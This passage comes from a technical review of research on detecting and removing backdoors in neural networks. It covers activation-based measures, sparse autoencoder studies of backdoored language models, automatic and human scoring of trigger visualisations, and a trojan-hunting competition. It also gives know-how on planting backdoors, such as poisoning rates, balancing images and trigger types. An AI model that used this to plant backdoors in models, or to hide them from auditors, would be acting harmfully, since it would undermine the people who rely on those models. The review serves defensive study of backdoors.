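BackdoorBench's trigger activation change comes from the same comparison of images with and without the trigger. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, defined it for channel k as

TACₖ = mean ‖hₖ(x) − hₖ(x′)‖,

where hₖ is the channel's whole grid of activations. For a single neuron, this is the average absolute change, which is how *BackdoorBench* (2024) describes it. The corresponding entry of r is the average change with its sign. If a trigger raises a neuron by 3 on half the images and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the neuron's trigger activation change is 3, but its entry in r is 0. The measure therefore shows how strongly each neuron reacts, while r shows which way the activations move together. A user who wants to steer a network needs the signs.

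The measure requires the trigger, which defenders generally don't have, so Zheng and colleagues used it to check a substitute computed from the weights alone, an upper bound on each channel's Lipschitz constant. In one network with a BadNets backdoor, most of the channels with the strongest responses to the trigger also had abnormally high bounds.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, instead estimate the signed change from clean images. For each class k, they find the shortest vector s that moves every clean image into that class when added to its penultimate activations:

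min ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(h(xᵢ) + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

This method applies Neural Cleanse's idea to activations instead of pixels and flags a class whose vector is unusually short. The optimisation problem is convex, so it has no misleading local solutions, and only the hardest image for each rival class matters. In a ten-class network, the vector for the target class correlated strongly with the activation change caused by the true trigger.

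As with Neural Cleanse, requiring s to work on every image suits a reliable trigger better than it suits the fork. Also, s is only a list of numbers, which a user could compare with the word vectors from TextCAVs to see whether "fork" is close. Iwahana and colleagues instead use s to retrain the network so that the backdoor stops working, which doesn't require knowing what the trigger looks like.

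### Sparse autoencoders and the TrojAI test

A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of candidate directions without a word list or a trigger. It rewrites an activation vector a as

a ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, with zⱼ ≥ 0,

where b is a constant, each dⱼ is a direction from a large dictionary, and zⱼ is the strength of feature j. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but keeps most of the zⱼ at zero, so each input uses only a few features. To interpret a feature, a person looks at the inputs that activate it. Most of the backdoor studies that use this method concern language models, where the inputs are pieces of text called tokens.

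Reese and colleagues used autoencoders to study two question-answering models from the TrojAI programme, one clean and one backdoored. If the word "playfully" appeared anywhere in the text, the backdoored model gave that word as its answer. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers. Some features were easy to interpret, such as one for quantities and one for music and other media.

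They then looked for a feature that responded to the backdoor. They collected Wikipedia passages that contained "playfully", others that contained "talkative" as a control, and others with neither word. They recorded the features that were active on neutral words in these passages, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", and measured the overlap between two sets of features as

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If the trigger activated a special feature, the overlap between passages with and without "playfully" should have been lower in the backdoored model than in the clean one. It was lower in several layers, but it was also lower for comparisons that didn't involve the trigger. Reese and colleagues could not conclude that the autoencoders had learned a backdoor feature, but they note that this doesn't mean autoencoders can't learn one.

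Such a feature would have been hard to detect with this test in any case. If the same 50 features are active in both sets and the trigger adds one more, the overlap falls only from 1 to 50/51, or about 0.98. Ordinary differences between passages could easily change the overlap by more than that. The overlap also doesn't reflect how strongly a feature responds, and the test did not cover the trigger word itself. The test compared one backdoored model with one clean one, so any other difference between the two could also have affected the result.

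### Detecting a trigger and causing the behaviour

Three studies from 2026 had clearer results, partly because the researchers knew more and partly because they intervened. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed three-word sequence. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the trigger from the effect of the changed weights. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that different backdoors share.

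| Study | Comparison used to find features | Use of the trigger | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | Passages with the trigger, a control word or neither, in a clean and a backdoored model | Known | None |
| Antoun and colleagues | Triggered prompts against translation requests and ordinary text, in one backdoored model | Known | Remove or amplify features |
| Zeng and colleagues | Clean and backdoored models, each with and without the trigger | Known for the analysis, not for choosing features to correct | Set features to a clean model's values |
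| Mahmoud and colleagues | Clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts | Known for three backdoors, then tested on others | Suppress or amplify features |

The interventions matter because a feature can respond to a trigger without affecting the output. In the penultimate layer of an image classifier, a fork neuron adds wₜⱼhⱼ(x), its weight times its activation, to the cicada logit. If that weight is zero, the neuron can respond to every fork and still have no effect on the logit. In earlier layers, the user can't read the effect from one weight and has to change the feature and measure how the output changes.

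Antoun and colleagues found this difference in their larger, 8-billion-parameter model. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on every triggered prompt and no others. Halfway through the model, they found features with perfect scores in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Removing the candidates from one such run had no effect, and amplifying them produced French on at most 1% of ordinary prompts. Features in the residual stream gave much more control. Removing a selected group reduced the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and amplifying a single feature made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. These figures come from the best settings they tried, so a typical autoencoder would do worse.

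Removing a feature tests whether the backdoor depends on it, while amplifying it tests whether it is enough to produce the backdoor's output. Removing the selected German features reduced the rate of switching to German from 92% to zero, but amplifying them at that layer never produced German. Antoun and colleagues think this is because less than 1% of the training text was in German. Mahmoud and colleagues found that amplifying one feature produced a backdoor's wrong sentiment labels on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it did not stop the trigger from working. The trigger probably had another route to the same output. Amplification is particularly weak evidence that a feature belongs to the backdoor in the language-switching models, because amplifying a feature that only represents French could also produce French.

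Some features only reflect a decision the model has already made. In the last layer of the larger model, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts and promoted common French words. Removing the selected features from that layer did not lower the rate of French, which was 71% before and 77% after. An auditor who found such a feature would learn what the backdoor does but very little about what triggers it.

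Zeng and colleagues can separate these cases more finely because they compare four conditions. One of their features had an average strength of 14.1 with both the trigger and the changed weights, but only 0.4 with either alone and 0.5 with neither. Another had a strength of 2.8 in the clean model and about 9.7 in the backdoored one, with or without the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues compare the two models only on triggered prompts, so their ranking could include features of the second kind, which reflect the retraining rather than the trigger.

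The mix of these kinds of feature depended on how the attacker planted the backdoor. When the attacker changed the labels of the poisoned examples, as with the fork, 27 to 35 of the 60 most influential features responded mainly to the combination of trigger and changed weights. When the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already had the target label, 10 to 16 did, and more of the influential features also took part in ordinary processing. These counts come from one model and one dataset, but they suggest that even a good dictionary won't always contain a feature for the trigger alone.

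### What happens when the trigger is unknown

Knowing the trigger makes detection easy even without an autoencoder. Reese and colleagues used the difference between average activations, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did, to recognise prompts that activated backdoors in 40 language models. They computed each direction from labelled examples of the trigger it was meant to detect. The median AUC in the best layer was 0.993. Adding part of the trigger to the clean prompts had little effect, so the direction was not just responding to the last word.

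Mahmoud and colleagues tried to detect triggers absent from their classifier's training data. Using one backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, they chose ten autoencoder features and trained a classifier on them. On other backdoors, its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. This is better than chance but far below what Reese and colleagues achieved with known triggers, although the models and tasks also differ. Such a classifier flags suspicious prompts, so it is useful only if somebody submits a prompt that contains the trigger.

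Zeng and colleagues' correction method similarly needs some of the incoming prompts to contain the trigger, although the user doesn't have to know the trigger or the target. The method compares the incoming prompts with a small clean set, so that the trigger's features stand out, and resets the features that differ most to their values in a clean model. With a clean model finetuned for the same task, this reduced every attack success rate to 15.4% or less while mostly preserving accuracy. These rates come from the settings that reduced attack success most without much loss of accuracy, and a user who can't measure attack success wouldn't know which settings those are.

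Antoun and colleagues came closest to imitating a real audit by training autoencoders on text from which they had removed the trigger. These autoencoders still contained features that could switch the model into French on 91% of ordinary prompts and into German on 93%. But simply replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction almost stopped the trigger from working, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost the part of the activations that carried it. In a later layer, the trigger survived reconstruction, and removing features reduced the rate of switching to French from 75% to 39%. Antoun and colleagues still used triggered prompts to select the features, however. An auditor without such prompts would have tens of thousands of features to look through, and the ones for French and German would look normal in a model meant to write both languages.

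## Automatic scores for visualisations

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can score a visualisation without human judges. Different scores test different tasks. Overlap with the trigger's pixels tests localisation within an image. Distance from normal networks can test detection of a backdoored network or localisation of triggered images. Classifiers trained on synthesised images test only detection. Direct comparison with the planted trigger comes closest to testing identification.

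### Overlap with a known patch

Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on the patch triggers in their benchmark. They gave the methods something a user would not have, 100 images that already contained a trigger. For each image they made a mask with the value 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the mask m and the attribution map a:

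r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)² ),

where i runs over the pixels and ā and m̄ are averages. The correlation is 1 if the map has one value throughout the patch and a single lower value everywhere else. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers 4,096 of an image's 50,176 pixels. A map that evenly highlights exactly half of the patch scores 0.69, and one that highlights the whole patch and an equal area somewhere else scores 0.67. The score therefore can't tell a user whether a map missed part of the trigger or included too much.

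As a baseline, Casper and colleagues used an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and ignores the network. An attribution method that scores no higher may be doing little more than tracing outlines. They ran the test on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patch triggers, and only occlusion beat the baseline consistently. Five other methods, not including Integrated Gradients, did slightly better than the baseline on average.

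Occlusion covers one region R of the image at a time and measures how far the target logit falls:

a(R) = zₜ(x) − zₜ(x with R covered).

Suppose a photograph of a wallet contains the smiley emoji, which makes the network classify the image as "bullfrog". Covering the emoji should lower the bullfrog logit sharply, while covering the wallet's clasp should hardly change it. Every pixel in the covered region gets the same score, which suits a mask that has the same value throughout the patch. Integrated Gradients scores each pixel separately, and neighbouring pixels in the emoji can get large values of opposite sign. This lowers the correlation with the mask even if most of the large values lie inside the patch.

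Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found that methods based on simple gradients consistently located triggers better when they took absolute values. The maps in the 2023 test had values between −1 and 1, so some of the 16 methods may have scored poorly partly because of how the test treated negative values. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues also found that methods based on simple gradients, and those in the Integrated Gradients family, located triggers better when they explained logits instead of probabilities.

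Occlusion does not do well in every test, either. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) compared seven attribution methods on 36 backdoored ImageNet networks. They scored each map by drawing a box around its most prominent region and dividing that box's overlap with the trigger's box by the total area the two boxes covered. For a ResNet-50 with randomly placed triggers of 20 by 20 pixels, occlusion had the best average score of the seven, at 0.68. For triggers of 60 by 60 pixels, it had the worst, at 0.11.

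Casper and colleagues' patches were about as large as the bigger of these triggers and also appeared at random positions, so the trigger's size can't explain the disagreement, but the size of the occluding window might. Lin and colleagues used default settings, and a window much smaller than the trigger leaves most of it visible, so the network may still give the target label. The scores also differ, in that a few stray pixels can make a box much larger but barely change a correlation. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works poorly for very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

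### Restoring the highlighted pixels

Overlap doesn't show whether a map has found the part of the trigger that changes the network's output. Lin and colleagues also replaced the pixels inside each box with those of the original image, and counted how often the network returned to the true label. In one test on a ResNet-50, with small triggers of different shapes in the corner, the method LIME had an overlap of only 0.17, but replacing the pixels in its boxes restored the true label every time. A box that contained the whole trigger but was six times its size would give this result. In a test on an AlexNet, one map covered nearly all of a small trigger, but the few trigger pixels it missed were enough to keep the wrong label.

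Yang and colleagues' benchmark, BackX, restores only the most highlighted pixels. If x is the clean image, x̃ the same image with the trigger, and S a mask that selects the top k% of pixels in the attribution map, the restored image is

x̂ = (1 − S) ⊙ x̃ + S ⊙ x.

They measure how often x̂ still receives the target label and what share of the trigger's pixels S contains. They also check that the true class's logit recovers as the target's falls, because a map could pick out pixels that weaken the target class without restoring the correct answer. All nine methods they tested were better at lowering the target logit than at restoring the true one.

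Yang and colleagues unexpectedly found that making the trigger more visible did not make it easier to locate. They suggest that a network can learn an obvious trigger without much fine adjustment of its weights, which leaves less for an attribution method to detect. Their benchmark can't settle the disagreement between the two earlier tests because it leaves out occlusion, which they consider unreliable and slow.

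Restoration requires a clean and a triggered version of each image, so these scores are useful for choosing between attribution methods rather than for examining a suspect network.

### Distance from normal networks

The comparison with normal networks that Denain and Steinhardt used doesn't depend on where the trigger is, so it works for synthesised pictures such as Caricatures as well as for attribution maps. For an image x and a layer with activations h, the Caricature is

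x* = argmax_{x′} h(x′)·h(x),

the picture whose activations have the largest dot product with those of x. The dot product grows when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and also when those of x′ get stronger, so the picture exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in x. In practice, Denain and Steinhardt ran 512 steps of optimisation with the usual regularisation.

Pairs of visualisations were compared using LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). LPIPS passes both images through a separate network trained on photographs and adds up the differences between their activations at several layers, with weights chosen to match people's judgements of similarity. Shifting a striped texture by one stripe's width can change nearly every pixel but should affect the LPIPS distance much less.

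Let z be the suspect network's visualisation of an image, z₁ to zₙ those of the n normal networks, and d the LPIPS distance. The anomaly score is

A = [ (1/n) Σᵢ d(z, zᵢ) ] / [ (2/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} d(zᵢ, zⱼ) ].

With 12 normal networks, the numerator averages 12 distances and the denominator 66. If the suspect's visualisation is 0.42 from the normal ones on average, and the normal ones are 0.35 from each other on average, the score is 0.42/0.35 = 1.2. The suspect's visualisation is then 20% further from the normal ones than they are from each other.

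A suspect network counts as detected only if its average score is higher than that of every normal network, because some normal networks are also more unusual than others. For example, a suspect with an average score of 1.2 is detected if the highest normal average is 1.1, but not if it is 1.3.

This rule makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but 12 networks allow only a coarse test. A thirteenth normal network would have the highest score by chance about 8% of the time (1 in 13). Taken literally, the formula also includes each normal network's distance of zero from itself, which would lower the normal networks' average score to 11/12 and make suspects slightly easier to detect.

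The table gives the results for the six backdoored networks, and each range covers their AUROCs. Localisation here means telling triggered images from clean ones by their anomaly scores.

| Visualisation | Networks detected | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 of 6 | 94–99% |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 95–99% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 96–100% |
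| Caricatures, average of seven layers | 6 of 6 | – |
| Caricatures, earliest layer | 3 of 6 | 37–52% |
| Caricatures, deepest layer | 0 of 6 | 69–93% |

With 40 images of each kind, an AUROC between 40% and 60% is indistinguishable from guessing. Three of the seven Caricature layers scored 60% or lower for every backdoored network, and three others scored above 60% for only some of them.

The perfect detection result for Caricatures depends on averaging scores across layers. No single layer was enough to detect all six networks, and the deepest layer, which localised best, detected none. Averaging probably helps because random differences between normal networks partly cancel across layers, while a backdoor may shift several layers at once. A user who looked at Caricatures of only one layer could easily miss the backdoor.

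Detection also depends on the network that LPIPS uses to compare images. The figures above come from AlexNet. When Denain and Steinhardt switched to VGG, Guided Backpropagation detected only one of the six backdoored networks, and Caricatures detected five. With SqueezeNet, Guided Backpropagation detected five and Caricatures detected all six. Denain and Steinhardt call their results robust to the choice of distance, which is fair for Caricatures and for localisation by attribution maps, but not for detecting backdoors with Guided Backpropagation.

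Integrated Gradients did very well at localisation here, but it did not clearly outperform an edge detector in Casper and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because an attribution map can change a great deal when a trigger appears and still not cover the trigger neatly. If every network's map follows the outlines in a photograph, those outlines add little to the anomaly score, because the normal networks' maps contain them too, but they count as errors when the map is compared with the patch's mask.

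Denain and Steinhardt also trained three networks, each without any images of one ImageNet class. Each network got every image of its missing class wrong, but none of the five methods detected any of the three networks using distances computed with AlexNet. One class makes up about 1 in 1,000 of the training images, whereas Casper and colleagues relabelled 1 in 1,500 to plant the fork. This gives some reason to doubt that Caricatures would detect the fork, though the comparison is loose because removing a class isn't the same as planting a new association.

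A real user would also find it harder to collect normal networks as alike as the 12 in this study. Reference networks from different developers would produce more varied visualisations, which would raise the denominator and hide small anomalies. Denain and Steinhardt point out that a large new model may differ from every older one for harmless reasons.

### Classifiers trained on synthesised images

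A detector can also learn from examples how visualisations of backdoored networks differ from those of clean ones. *Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2023) describes one called TRIGS. For each class, TRIGS synthesises one picture that maximises that class's logit and another that minimises it, with penalties for noise and extreme pixel values. It then stacks the pictures for all classes into a single input for a second network, which has been trained on many labelled examples to tell clean networks from backdoored ones.

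Looking for a trigger by minimising a logit avoids some of the competition between forks and insects. Training on images with a fork teaches the network to raise the cicada logit relative to all the others, which it can do partly by lowering the others. A fork might therefore help to minimise the logit for "wallet", "bee" or any of the other 997 classes. When logits are maximised instead, there is much reason to expect a fork only in the picture for "cicada".

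Hussein and colleagues tested TRIGS on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and ImageNet. The ImageNet classifiers were vision transformers, and the rest were convolutional networks. Each test set contained 100 clean and 100 backdoored classifiers. The figures are average AUCs.

| Input to the detector | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
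| Minimising pictures | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Maximising pictures | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Pixel statistics of both | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The last row replaces the stack with 33 summary images. These show statistics such as the minimum, median and maximum across the pictures at each pixel position, so the number of summary images does not grow with the number of classes.

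The minimising pictures did better in every test. The CIFAR-10 networks had triggers in the corners of the image, and Hussein and colleagues could see traces of the trigger in the corners of these pictures. They also compared TRIGS with K-Arm, whose AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.56, about the same as guessing. K-Arm did much better in other tests, so this seems too low to be a fair measure of it. Hussein and colleagues scored it only by the size of the trigger it recovered.

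TRIGS needs a large collection of labelled networks. For the ImageNet test, the detector learned from 1,000 vision transformers, each of which required 2,000 synthesised pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, performance fell little when the number of labelled networks dropped from 1,000 to 250, but 100 were too few. When these labelled networks had a different architecture from the networks being tested, the AUC was roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Neural Cleanse's outlier test is also automatic, but it needs no labelled networks.

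The detector may also fail on triggers unlike those in its training networks. The test networks did contain new triggers, but these were all small patches that worked on any image, as in training. *TrojanInterpret* (Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues) suggests that the type of trigger matters a great deal. Its method also synthesises pictures that maximise or minimise an output, but then adds random triggers to them, makes saliency maps from the suspect network, and gives a classifier histograms of the values in these maps. The classifier's average AUC was 0.84 for triggers blended into the whole image and only 0.57 for patches.

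Those figures need some caution because Pilipenko and colleagues also report an average accuracy of 96% on the blended triggers. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, that accuracy would imply an AUC of at least 0.92, so the two measures don't seem to come from the same test. However, the difference between blended triggers and patches appears in both measures and on all four datasets they used.

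The classifier can use any statistical difference between the two groups, even if the pictures contain no recognisable trigger. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) detects backdoors without pictures, by training a linear classifier on the preprocessed weights of many clean and backdoored networks.

### Distance from the planted trigger

To score identification automatically, researchers can compare the recovered trigger with the planted one, number by number. A competition run by the European Space Agency in 2025 did this for networks that forecast spacecraft measurements, as Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*. Each network received 400 time steps of three measurements and predicted the next 400. The organisers trained a clean network and then retrained copies of it so that, when a certain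 pattern T was added to the input X, the forecast repeated the pattern:

f(X + T) ≈ f(X) + T.

Contestants received 45 of these retrained networks, the clean original and clean data. They knew that each trigger lasted 75 time steps, but not its shape or which of the three measurements it affected. An answer for one network therefore consisted of N = 75 × 3 = 225 numbers. If yᵢ are the numbers in the planted trigger and ŷᵢ those in the answer, the error is

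(1/N) Σᵢ min( |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / R, 1 ),

where R is the range of the planted trigger, counting zero as one of its values. Dividing by R makes strong and weak triggers comparable, and the limit of 1 stops a few wild values from dominating the result.

Suppose the trigger adds 0.05 to one measurement for all 75 steps and leaves the other two unchanged, so R is 0.05. An answer with the right shape but a height of 0.04 is wrong by a fifth of the range at 75 of the 225 positions, which gives an error of 0.067. A blank answer, with zero everywhere, is wrong by the full range at those 75 positions but right at the other 150, so its error is only 0.333.

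Blank answers scored even better in the competition, with an average error of 0.173, so a low error should be compared with that figure. The organisers' method, adapted from Neural Cleanse, reached 0.150. Of the 217 teams, about half did better than a blank answer and 34% did better than the organisers' method. The winning team's error was 0.044, about a quarter of the blank answer's. These final scores covered 30 of the 45 networks, and contestants could check their progress on the other 15 during the competition.

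The best answers were close enough to the planted triggers for a person to recognise most of the shapes. The first- and third-placed teams reconstructed an irregular, rapidly switching pattern that the organisers had generated at random so that nobody could guess it. The second-placed team blurred this pattern by smoothing its answer.

Part of this success depends on the type of backdoor. The winner started from 35 simple shapes, improved the best one by local search and gradient descent, and also repeatedly replaced the candidate δ with the network's response to it:

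δ ← f(X + δ) − f(X).

If δ is close to the trigger, the response may be even closer, because the network was trained to repeat the trigger in its forecast. An image classifier's output doesn't show the trigger in this way, because a picture with a fork produces only the label "cicada". The winning method also took over 13 hours for the 45 networks, compared with about one hour for the second-placed team's, even though the trigger's length was known.

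The error can also be misleading when an answer is right except for its position, because such an answer can score worse than a blank one. Suppose the trigger is a pulse that lasts ten steps in one measurement. A blank answer has an error of 10/225, or 0.044. An answer with the right pulse, but ten steps late, misses the true pulse and adds a false one, so its error is 20/225, or 0.089.

Kotowski and colleagues tried to leave out the triggers most prone to this problem, but it still affected some answers. For a short wave that faded at both ends, the top three teams all recovered roughly the right shape but failed to centre it. The backdoored network responded in much the same way to slightly shifted copies, so the teams could learn little from its behaviour about which copy the organisers had planted. Similarly, Neural Cleanse recovered image patterns that activated the backdoor but didn't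 look like the attacker's.

One of the 45 networks had no backdoor, which tested for false alarms. The only correct answer for it was blank, and any other answer counted as almost completely wrong. The top three teams answered correctly, but the second-placed team set its answer to zero by hand after its search repeatedly failed to converge. A single such network gives little evidence of how often these methods would report a trigger where none exists.

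The fork would be harder to score this way because it has no single correct image. A picture of a different fork, at another angle and on another background, could differ from any reference image at almost every pixel and still let the user identify the trigger. A useful score would have to depend on what the picture shows, which is why Casper and colleagues used human judges and also tried CLIP as a substitute.

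## Scoring by human recognition of planted triggers

Casper and colleagues scored visualisations by showing them to people and counting how many picked the right trigger from a list. All the visualisations came from the ResNet-50 that contains the fork backdoor.

### The network and its triggers

The network has twelve backdoors with public triggers. Casper and colleagues drew the target classes, and the source classes of the class-universal triggers, at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They chose triggers that were visually varied and easy for the general public to recognise. The success rates below come from their competition report.

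| Trigger | Type | Source class | Target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% |
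| Wood grain | Style | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The four triggers that the researchers kept secret for the SaTML competition were also natural features: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Their success rates ranged from 17.6% to 40.0%.

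To rebuild the benchmark, a researcher would continue training a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet for two more passes over poisoned data. Patch and style triggers go into 1 in every 3,000 training images, and each natural feature accounts for 1 relabelled image in every 1,500. If these rates apply to each trigger separately, about 430 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images would carry each patch or style trigger, and about 850 would be relabelled for each natural feature. The green star goes only on wallets, and ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so about a third of the wallets would carry the star and the label "orangutan".

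The class-universal triggers also need the balancing images, in which the star appears on other objects that keep their correct labels. Without these, every training image with a star would be labelled "orangutan", and the network could learn a universal backdoor that works without the wallet.

The patches have varied colours, blurred edges and some random pixel noise. The other two types of trigger are harder to reproduce. Casper told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the style algorithm sometimes wiped out the contents of a photograph and sometimes barely changed it. For the natural features, the researchers adjusted an object detector's threshold until it flagged the right number of photographs. The detector made mistakes, and objects such as forks vary in shape, angle and position, which probably explains the low success rates. At the time, Casper was withholding the poisoning code because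 the choice of detector could have helped contestants guess the secret triggers.

One version of the paper reports a loss of clean accuracy below 2 percentage points, rather than 2.9, and a success rate of at least 40% for all but one of the natural features. In the table above, only the donut reaches 40%.

### The survey

Each survey question showed the ten images with the best loss from one method, generally out of 100 candidates, and asked which of eight options they resembled. The options were pictures for patch and style triggers and words for natural features. The researchers chose incorrect options similar to the trigger in colour or meaning to make the questions moderately difficult.

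The researchers ran ten surveys, one for each of nine methods and one that showed the images from all nine together. Each went to a separate group of 100 people, because someone who had recognised a fork in one method's images could have answered "fork" for the next method without seeing one there. Each survey had twelve questions about triggers and one with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got the obvious one wrong.

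The participants were English-speaking adults who do online tasks for pay, and nobody told them how the methods work. Casper expects people who know the methods to do better, and gave AXRP an example. For the fork trigger, the method that finetunes an image generator produced an image resembling a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes. Participants tended to choose "bowl". Casper would probably have chosen "fork", because the stripes resemble tines and because stripes often strongly affect the feature detectors inside networks.

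Casper therefore described the survey results as "a probable floor". *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) takes the same view of its own study, in which 312 crowdworkers described visualised features in their own words. Crowdworkers don't routinely debug networks, so engineers would probably learn more from the same images. This is plausible, but Casper's informal test on colleagues gives it little support. The colleagues usually got about two out of four right, close to the 49% that untrained participants reached with the images from all nine methods.

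### Sampling error and guessing

If a share p of n participants choose the correct trigger, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

The standard error of a proportion p is largest when p is 0.5. With 100 participants, it is then √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so Casper and colleagues give 5 percentage points as the upper limit. The limit would be slightly higher for any survey that excluded participants who failed the attention check. When two methods are compared on one trigger, the standard error of the difference between their scores can reach √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

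Someone who picks at random from eight options is right 12.5% of the time. At that rate the standard error is 3.3 points, and a score above 19% would be unlikely from random guessing. But ten surveys of twelve questions produce 120 scores, and two or three of these would probably be above 19% even if every participant guessed every time.

An average over all twelve questions is more precise. If the answers are independent, its standard error is at most 5/√12, or about 1.4 points, though it could be larger because the same people answer every question. The best average was 49%, for all nine methods combined. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* asked entrants to reach 50%, so an entry no better than the existing record could have met the target by luck.

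Some of the 49% must come from lucky guesses. The standard correction assumes that a share k of participants recognise the trigger and that everyone else picks at random:

p = k + (1 − k)/8, so k = (p − 0.125) / 0.875.

For p = 0.49, k is about 0.42. On this assumption, 42% recognised the trigger and another 7% guessed it.

However, people who don't recognise a trigger may not pick at random. In the scores Reese and colleagues list for FEUD, the competition entry that captions and redraws a rough patch, only 3% of participants chose the apple when it was the right answer. The formula turns this into −11%, which is impossible for a share of people. Something in the images or captions must have drawn participants to a wrong option. The formula can also overestimate recognition. If everybody rules out four of the options and guesses among the rest, 25% will be right, and the formula will give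 a recognition rate of 14% even though nobody recognised the trigger.

### How far an average over twelve triggers reaches

FEUD's scores ranged from 3% for the apple to 92% for the clownfish, with an average of 45%. If the answers are independent, the sampling error of this average is only about 1 point, but that covers only the variation between groups of participants tested on the same twelve triggers. Estimating the average for new triggers requires treating the twelve as a sample from a larger set. The scores have a standard deviation of 37 points, so the standard error becomes 37/√12, or about 11 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 68%. Surveying 10,000 people instead of 100 would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few triggers.

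Even this interval assumes that the triggers are a random sample, and they aren't. FEUD averaged 59% on patches, 63% on natural features and 12.5% on styles, the rate expected from guessing. Without the four styles, its overall average would have been 61%, so the average depends heavily on the mix of triggers the researchers chose. The average also excludes triggers people can't see, such as WaNet's slight warp, because the researchers deliberately left them out.

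A strong backdoor can be hard to recognise. Elephant skin changed the label every time, but only 5% of FEUD's participants identified it, compared with 85% for the fork. Since all the natural features have low success rates and all the patches and styles have high ones, the benchmark can't separate the effect of trigger type from the effect of backdoor strength.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant harmless habits in language models, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They controlled for the strength of each habit by adjusting the training so that the different versions of a model showed it about equally often. Tools that read the models' activations still revealed the habit much more clearly in some versions than in others. Which training method made this easiest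 varied with the habit, the tool and the model. Casper and colleagues finetuned all their backdoors into one network. If image classifiers behave similarly, the same twelve triggers could get quite different scores in a network trained with the poisoned data from the start.

### CLIP as a substitute for people

Surveys cost money and take time, so Casper and colleagues also had CLIP answer the questions. CLIP turns the visualisation into a list of numbers v and each option k into a list lₖ. The probability it gives to option k is

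pₖ = exp(c · cos(v, lₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(c · cos(v, lⱼ)),

where cos is cosine similarity and c is a constant that magnifies small differences. If c is 100, an option with a similarity of 0.30 gets about seven times the probability of one with 0.28. For patches and styles, CLIP compares the visualisation with the pictures that people chose from. For natural features, it compares the visualisation with the words.

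For most methods, the score is the probability of the correct option, averaged over the ten images. For pictures of internal neurons, Casper and colleagues used only the image that CLIP classified with the highest confidence, because each of the ten shows a different neuron and most may have nothing to do with the trigger. Suppose the correct answer is "fork". If one image gets 0.9 for "spoon" and 0.05 for "fork", and another gets 0.6 for "fork", the score is 0.05, because the first image has the most confident classification. Averaging the two images would give 0.325. One confident mistake can therefore decide the score, which makes it risky to compare internal neurons with other methods on this measure.

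CLIP's scores aren't directly comparable with the survey's either, although guessing gives 12.5% in both. If CLIP assigns a probability of 0.3 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of the other seven for every image, it always ranks the correct option first but scores only 30%. People who always chose the correct option would score 100%.

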